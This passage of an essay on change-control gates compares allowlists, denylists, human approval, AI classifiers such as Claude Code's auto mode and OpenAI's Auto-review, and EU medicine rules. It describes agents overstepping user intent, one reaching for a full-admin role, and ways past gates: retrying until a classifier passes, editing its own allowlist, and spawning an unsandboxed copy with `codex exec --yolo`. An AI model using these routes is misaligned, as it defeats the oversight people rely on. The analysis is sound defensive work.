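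Like any allowlist entry, a standard change can be too broad. Companies are tempted to approve "update server settings" instead of "add disk space" because the broader entry covers more of the 1,000 changes, but it could also cover opening the server to the internet.

### Going around the gate

People who can't get a change approved sometimes make it anyway or remove the gate, as did the developers who switched off Docker's filter. These workarounds don't appear in the gate's records, so a company may think its gate is working well while the riskiest changes bypass it.

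Suppose a share w of the people whose changes Acme refuses find another route, and that the detour costs them as much time as waiting would have. Refusing then prevents only (1 − w)H of the harm, and the threshold becomes

q > B / (B + (1 − w)H).

If half of the refused changes to systems with customer records bypass the gate, the monthly saving from refusing falls from $15,100 to $2,600. These changes may also be harder to find because nobody recorded them. If that doubles the harm from each one to $100,000, the gate prevents no harm on balance, and Acme loses $9,900 a month to delays.

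There is little evidence of how often people bypass change controls, since they have good reason to hide it. Someone at the Swedish bank Swedbank caused an outage by making a change outside the official process. High Scalability quotes the regulator's finding that none of the bank's control mechanisms had caught the deviation. DZone's *Change control doesn't work* recounts that the bank argued its controls were effective when people followed them, paid a fine and then added more controls. The case shows that a control can look sound on paper because it covers only the changes that go through it. Neither account explains why the person skipped the process, so we can't tell whether strictness was to blame.

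Engineers can use an official emergency route as a workaround. Emergency changes made up 3–5% of all changes in the FCA's sample, but almost 20% at some firms. Some engineers may have used the label to avoid a queue, though the FCA suggests instead that firms with more old technology have more emergencies. Emergency changes caused a new incident 1.5% of the time, slightly below the average for all changes, although staff may have recorded some of the damage under the incident they were trying to fix. DORA advises making the ordinary process fast enough for emergencies too, which would remove the main legitimate reason for a second route.

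### Who pays for a denylist?

AWS recommends deny rules partly because nobody has to update them when AWS adds a service. That saves work for the people who write the rules, but a default-permit gate also causes problems later, often for other people.

Harm that a denylist lets through is easy to overlook because it comes to light late, when whoever chose the default may have moved to another job. If Acme makes 50 unlisted changes a month and each has a 1% chance of being harmful (q = 1%), the chance that none is harmful is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. So in about three months out of five, the denylist lets nothing harmful through, while an allowlist would have blocked 50 harmless changes at a cost of $10,000. Anyone who compared the two in such a month would choose the denylist, even on the systems where it loses $15,100 a month on average.

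The people harmed may not work for the company. Firms in the FCA's sample averaged 80 customer-facing incidents each from failed changes in 2019. Suppose a leak costs Acme $2,000 in staff time and costs its customers $48,000 in fraud and trouble. Acme's own threshold is 9%, so at a q of 1% it saves $8,900 a month by letting unlisted changes through. When the customers' losses are included, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and letting those changes through costs $15,100 a month more than refusing them. A fine or a duty to compensate customers would move some of the $48,000 onto Acme. Refusing would become cheaper for Acme too once its share of the harm from each leak passed $19,800.

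## What else can a gate do with an unlisted change?

The break-even rule covers only passing and refusing. A gate can also refer an unlisted change to a person or an AI model, try it somewhere harmless, or pass it on conditions. These options usually have smaller drawbacks than refusing everything unlisted, but each can let harmful changes through.

### Ask a person

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic links this to the habit of approving requests unread, which it calls approval fatigue.

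The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show that anyone was careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and someone who never reads them approves 100%, so their overall rates are nearly the same. To measure carelessness, we need to know how often people approve dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this. A research company gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and this drop is better evidence of fatigue than the 93%. But the testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful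 than they would be at work.

By the time of that experiment, real users were approving 97% of requests for single actions but rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before starting work. People may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because it is dangerous, but the gap suggests they do read some requests. A company that relies on human approval should therefore probably ask people to approve a whole Terraform plan rather than 50 separate commands.

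Many users avoid the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule allowing some shell commands, and many of those rules allowed any Python or Node script. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### Ask a model

Claude Code's auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, an AI model that labels each action as allowed or blocked:

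1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, pass without review, as do edits inside the project's folder and actions that the user's narrower allow rules cover.
2. For everything else, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If it says block, it considers the action again and reasons at length. This second verdict is final.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow an action. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages to guard against prompt injection.

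Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test | Error | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | false block | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | false pass | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | false pass | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false blocks but more than doubles the false passes. The 17% is the most realistic measure of missed harm, but it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

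Newer results are better. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. In a separate exercise, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with invented cases, and Anthropic's improvements in response cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions using manual approval and 2.4% of those using auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

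#### OpenAI's version

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, and a second AI agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and asked the user after three.

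The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. The 0.9% it refused may include correct refusals as well as false blocks if users approve as carelessly as Anthropic's testers did.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection in July 2026. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time without a gate and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so most of the resistance came from the models, not the gate. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

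#### Repeated attempts

An agent that keeps trying can get past a classifier too. Suppose each new version of a harmful action has an independent 17% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.83³ = 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that blocks one version will often block the next, but a limit on attempts is still essential. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. It also tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the refusal, which is better than Progent's advice to try other tools.

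OpenAI doesn't expect this kind of reviewer to offer firm guarantees. Its own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused.

### Try it somewhere harmless

A sandbox reduces the need for review because an action inside it can do little damage. By default, Codex can read files, edit a designated folder and run commands without network access. The protection ends when the work needs the network or the rest of the computer, as changes to cloud systems usually do. An agent can also do harm from inside the sandbox, for example by writing a flaw into code that somebody later runs elsewhere.

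For infrastructure, the nearest equivalent is a separate test account with invented data. Running a change there shows whether it works and what it creates, but can miss harm that depends on real data. Acme's "data share" would publish only invented records in the test account, so people might not notice the problem until it published real ones.

#### Dry runs

A dry run tests a new rule rather than a change. The gate checks real requests against the rule and logs what it would have refused, but lets the requests through. Google Cloud's *Test organization policies* explains how to keep one version of a rule live while testing another. A company with a denylist could try out an allowlist like this:

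```yaml
name: organizations/ORGANIZATION_ID/policies/gcp.restrictServiceUsage
spec:
  rules:
  - values:
      deniedValues:
      - file.googleapis.com
dryRunSpec:
  rules:
  - values:
      allowedValues:
      - compute.googleapis.com
      - storage.googleapis.com
```

The live denylist still blocks Filestore. If someone uses BigQuery, the request succeeds, but Google logs it as "ALLOWED" by the live rule and "DENIED" by the one in dry run. A team can search for that combination and use the results to move from default-permit to default-deny:

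1. Draft an allowlist from the services already in use and start the dry run.
2. Find out who made each logged request and why.
3. Add the services people need. If a request was harmful, the live denylist has just let it through, so prohibit it immediately.
4. Once the log contains only requests that the team wants to refuse, enforce the allowlist on a few projects. Google lets administrators select these with tags, which are labels attached to projects.
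5. Extend it to the remaining projects, with somebody available to approve missing entries quickly.

A team that skips the second step and adds everything in the log will approve its existing mistakes. The log also covers only what happened during the dry run. A 30-day dry run has about an 8% chance of including an annual one-day recovery exercise, so the team should add the services for such exercises by hand.

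A log without warnings can also mean that the dry run isn't working. In one of Google's examples, an organisation sets a dry-run rule, but a folder below it has its own live rule, which overrides the inherited dry run, so requests in that folder produce no warnings.

Turning on dry run can suspend existing protection. According to Google Cloud's *Enable dry-run mode*, turning it on in Google's gate for container images lets people deploy images that violate the policy. An administrator who used it to test a small edit to a live rule would stop enforcing that rule during the test.

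### Pass it on terms

Acme could also allow its new dashboard type for a limited time. Suppose the type is called `aws_error_dashboard`:

```rego
exceptions := {"aws_error_dashboard": "2027-01-31T00:00:00Z"}

excepted(t) if {
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns(exceptions[t])
}
```

Acme would then add the line `not excepted(r.type)` to the rule that refuses unreviewed types. From 31 January the gate would refuse the dashboard again unless someone had renewed the exception or approved the type permanently.

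But the expiry date applies only to new proposals. A dashboard built in January would keep running in February, and a firewall opening that somebody needed for only a week would stay open too. To make the opening temporary, Acme needs a separate program that closes it on the expiry date.

The gate can also allow the change on the condition that it starts small. If an online shop with 200 servers tries a new setting on two of them, a fault that crashes every server it reaches will affect about 1% of customers. Rare faults are harder to catch this way. If a fault spoils one order in 1,000 and the two servers handle 500 orders during the trial, there is a 61% chance that no order is spoiled and the shop extends the faulty setting to all 200 servers.

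The shop could also reverse the change automatically if errors rise. This requires a measurement that responds to the harm, and a public storage bucket produces no errors. The reversal also has to pass the gate, which will block it if a company has already removed the old version of a module from its allowlist.

None of these conditions can undo certain harms:

- Strangers keep the records they have copied.
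- Deleted data is gone unless there is a backup.
- The company can't unsend an email, and may not recover a payment.
- Replacing a stolen key stops further use but doesn't reverse what the thief has already done.

Starting small can limit some of these, but a change tried on 1% of customers can still leak their records. Anthropic's review of flagged sessions used a scale that takes reversibility into account. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A gate can pass a change on terms if the possible harm is at the lower end of such a scale, but changes that could do harm at the upper end should wait for review.

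### A default in the middle

European medicines law combines several of these ideas. A company that sells an authorised medicine needs to change things from time to time, such as a supplier, a test or the manufacturing process. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1234/2008* (2008), as amended, sorts most changes into three categories:

| Category | Likely effect on the medicine | Procedure |
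|---|---|---|
| Type IA | minimal or none | make the change, then report it within 12 months, or immediately for some kinds |
| Type IB | neither IA nor II | report it first and wait 30 days |
| Type II | may be significant | wait for approval, normally after a 60-day assessment |

Larger changes, such as a new strength, go through the same assessment as a new medicine. If the rules don't classify a change, it is type IB by default.

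This default used to be stricter. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1085/2003* (2003), which covered medicines authorised for the whole EU, a change counted as minor only if it was on a list, and almost any other change was type II. The 2008 regulation moved unclassified changes to the middle category from 2010. It was meant to let regulators concentrate on changes with a genuine impact, and its stated aims included making the system simpler and more flexible.

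#### How an unclassified change gets through

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the details of the various categories of variation* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. The company reports the change and explains in detail why it should count as type IB.
2. The regulator has seven days to check the category. If it thinks the change could significantly affect quality, safety or efficacy, it asks the company to apply again under type II.
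3. Otherwise a 30-day clock starts. If the regulator hasn't objected by the end, the law treats the change as accepted.
4. If the regulator objects, the company has 30 days to amend its proposal, and the regulator has another 30 to assess the new version. If the company doesn't amend it, the change is rejected.

A change that meets no objection therefore takes about 37 days, and one that needs an amendment can take about 97.

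The European Medicines Agency's *Classification of changes* gives the example of a working cell bank, a stock of cells from which a company makes a biological medicine. A company normally reports a new bank as type IB, under a code ending in "z" instead of one for a specific change. But the company can apply once, under type II, for approval of a procedure for preparing new banks. Later banks that follow the procedure need no report. Like the standard changes that IT departments use, this requires more review at the start and less later.

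#### How the list learns

A company that isn't sure how to classify an unforeseen change can ask the regulator for a recommendation before reporting it. Regulators can also ask their coordination group, a committee of national authorities. The recommendation must come within 60 days, and the authorities publish it without the company's confidential information so other companies can use it. Heads of Medicines Agencies' *Art.5 on Unforeseen Variations* links to a running list of these recommendations.

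Since a 2024 amendment, the European Medicines Agency must report each year on the recommendations that created new classifications, and the Commission must add them to the guidelines without undue delay. It can put them in the online version before the next full update, which may be years away. The previous guidelines, from 2013, applied until January 2026.

Acme could copy this by publishing each decision about an unlisted change and turning it into a rule. Then the second engineer to propose a dashboard wouldn't have to wait.

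Acme should be more careful about copying the rule that silence means acceptance. The rule keeps a slow regulator from blocking a harmless change forever, but it also lets through any change an overworked regulator doesn't get to. Medicine companies file detailed documents under their own names, and they can't send thousands of proposals a day the way an AI agent can. If Acme's reviewer could check 20 proposals a day and an agent made 100, then 80 would pass unread. Acme should treat an agent's unanswered proposals as refused, at least for changes that nobody can reverse.

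The regulation also lets a company provisionally restrict a medicine's use and tell the regulator at once if new information suggests that the medicine is dangerous. The restriction counts as accepted if the regulator doesn't object within 24 hours. The company files the formal application within 15 days. Acme could similarly let engineers close a public bucket first and explain later. In a recognised public health emergency, regulators can temporarily accept a change to a relevant vaccine with some data missing, but only if the vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks. The company must supply the missing data by a deadline.

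### A gate with several layers

These responses work best in combination with both kinds of list. A layered gate checks a proposed change in this order:

1. If the change is on a short denylist of "never-events", such as making customer records public, refuse it, whatever any other rule allows.
2. If its kind is on the allowlist and every value is within the approved limits, pass it.
3. Send everything else to review, including approved kinds with fields that nobody has considered.

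Acme's five proposed changes would then have these results:

| Proposed change | Layer that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private bucket from the approved module | allowlist and limits | pass |
| Public bucket written directly | never-events | refuse |
| Approved module set to public | never-events | refuse |
| New type: dashboard | review | pass, perhaps with an expiry date |
| New type: data share | review | refuse, if the reviewer recognises the danger |

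The list of never-events has to be short because its entries apply even in emergencies. Claude Code has a similar category, called "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Its classifier is designed never to approve these actions, even at the user's request. A user who still wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A model can review unlisted changes first and send the ones it refuses to a person. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unlisted changes are harmful, and the model misses 10% of harmful changes and blocks 1% of harmless ones. It would refuse nine harmful changes and about ten harmless ones. The person would see about 19 changes instead of 1,000, and nearly half would deserve refusal, so the person would be less tempted to approve by habit. But nobody would review the one harmful change that the model approved. The gate should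 therefore require a person's approval for irreversible changes, whatever the model decides.

#### Keeping the rules out of reach

All these layers fail if the proposer can edit them. Suppose the gate allows changes to its own allowlist. An agent that wants to make a prohibited change x can then do it in two steps:

1. propose adding x to the list, which the gate passes;
2. propose x, which is now on the list.

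Neither step breaks a rule, so the gate effectively permits everything. If Acme keeps its policy in the same folder as its Terraform files, and the gate reads the policy from the proposed version, one proposal could do both at once. The gate should instead load an approved copy from a place the proposer can't write to. Google Cloud requires a separate administrator role to change organisation policies, and auto mode's default rules block an agent from modifying its own permission settings.

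Tags and permissions need protection as well as the policy file. Google Cloud describes a rule that blocks a database service except in projects with a particular tag, so anyone who can attach the tag can grant the exception. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode stopped it, but anyone with that role could probably have changed many of the account's other controls.

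An allowlist entry can also let an agent start a process that the gate doesn't cover. Trębacz and colleagues found that one user's settings always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another copy of Codex with its approvals and sandbox switched off. The first copy could have followed every rule while the second acted without restriction. So the program that applies approved changes should hold the credentials for changing live systems, not the agent that proposes the changes.
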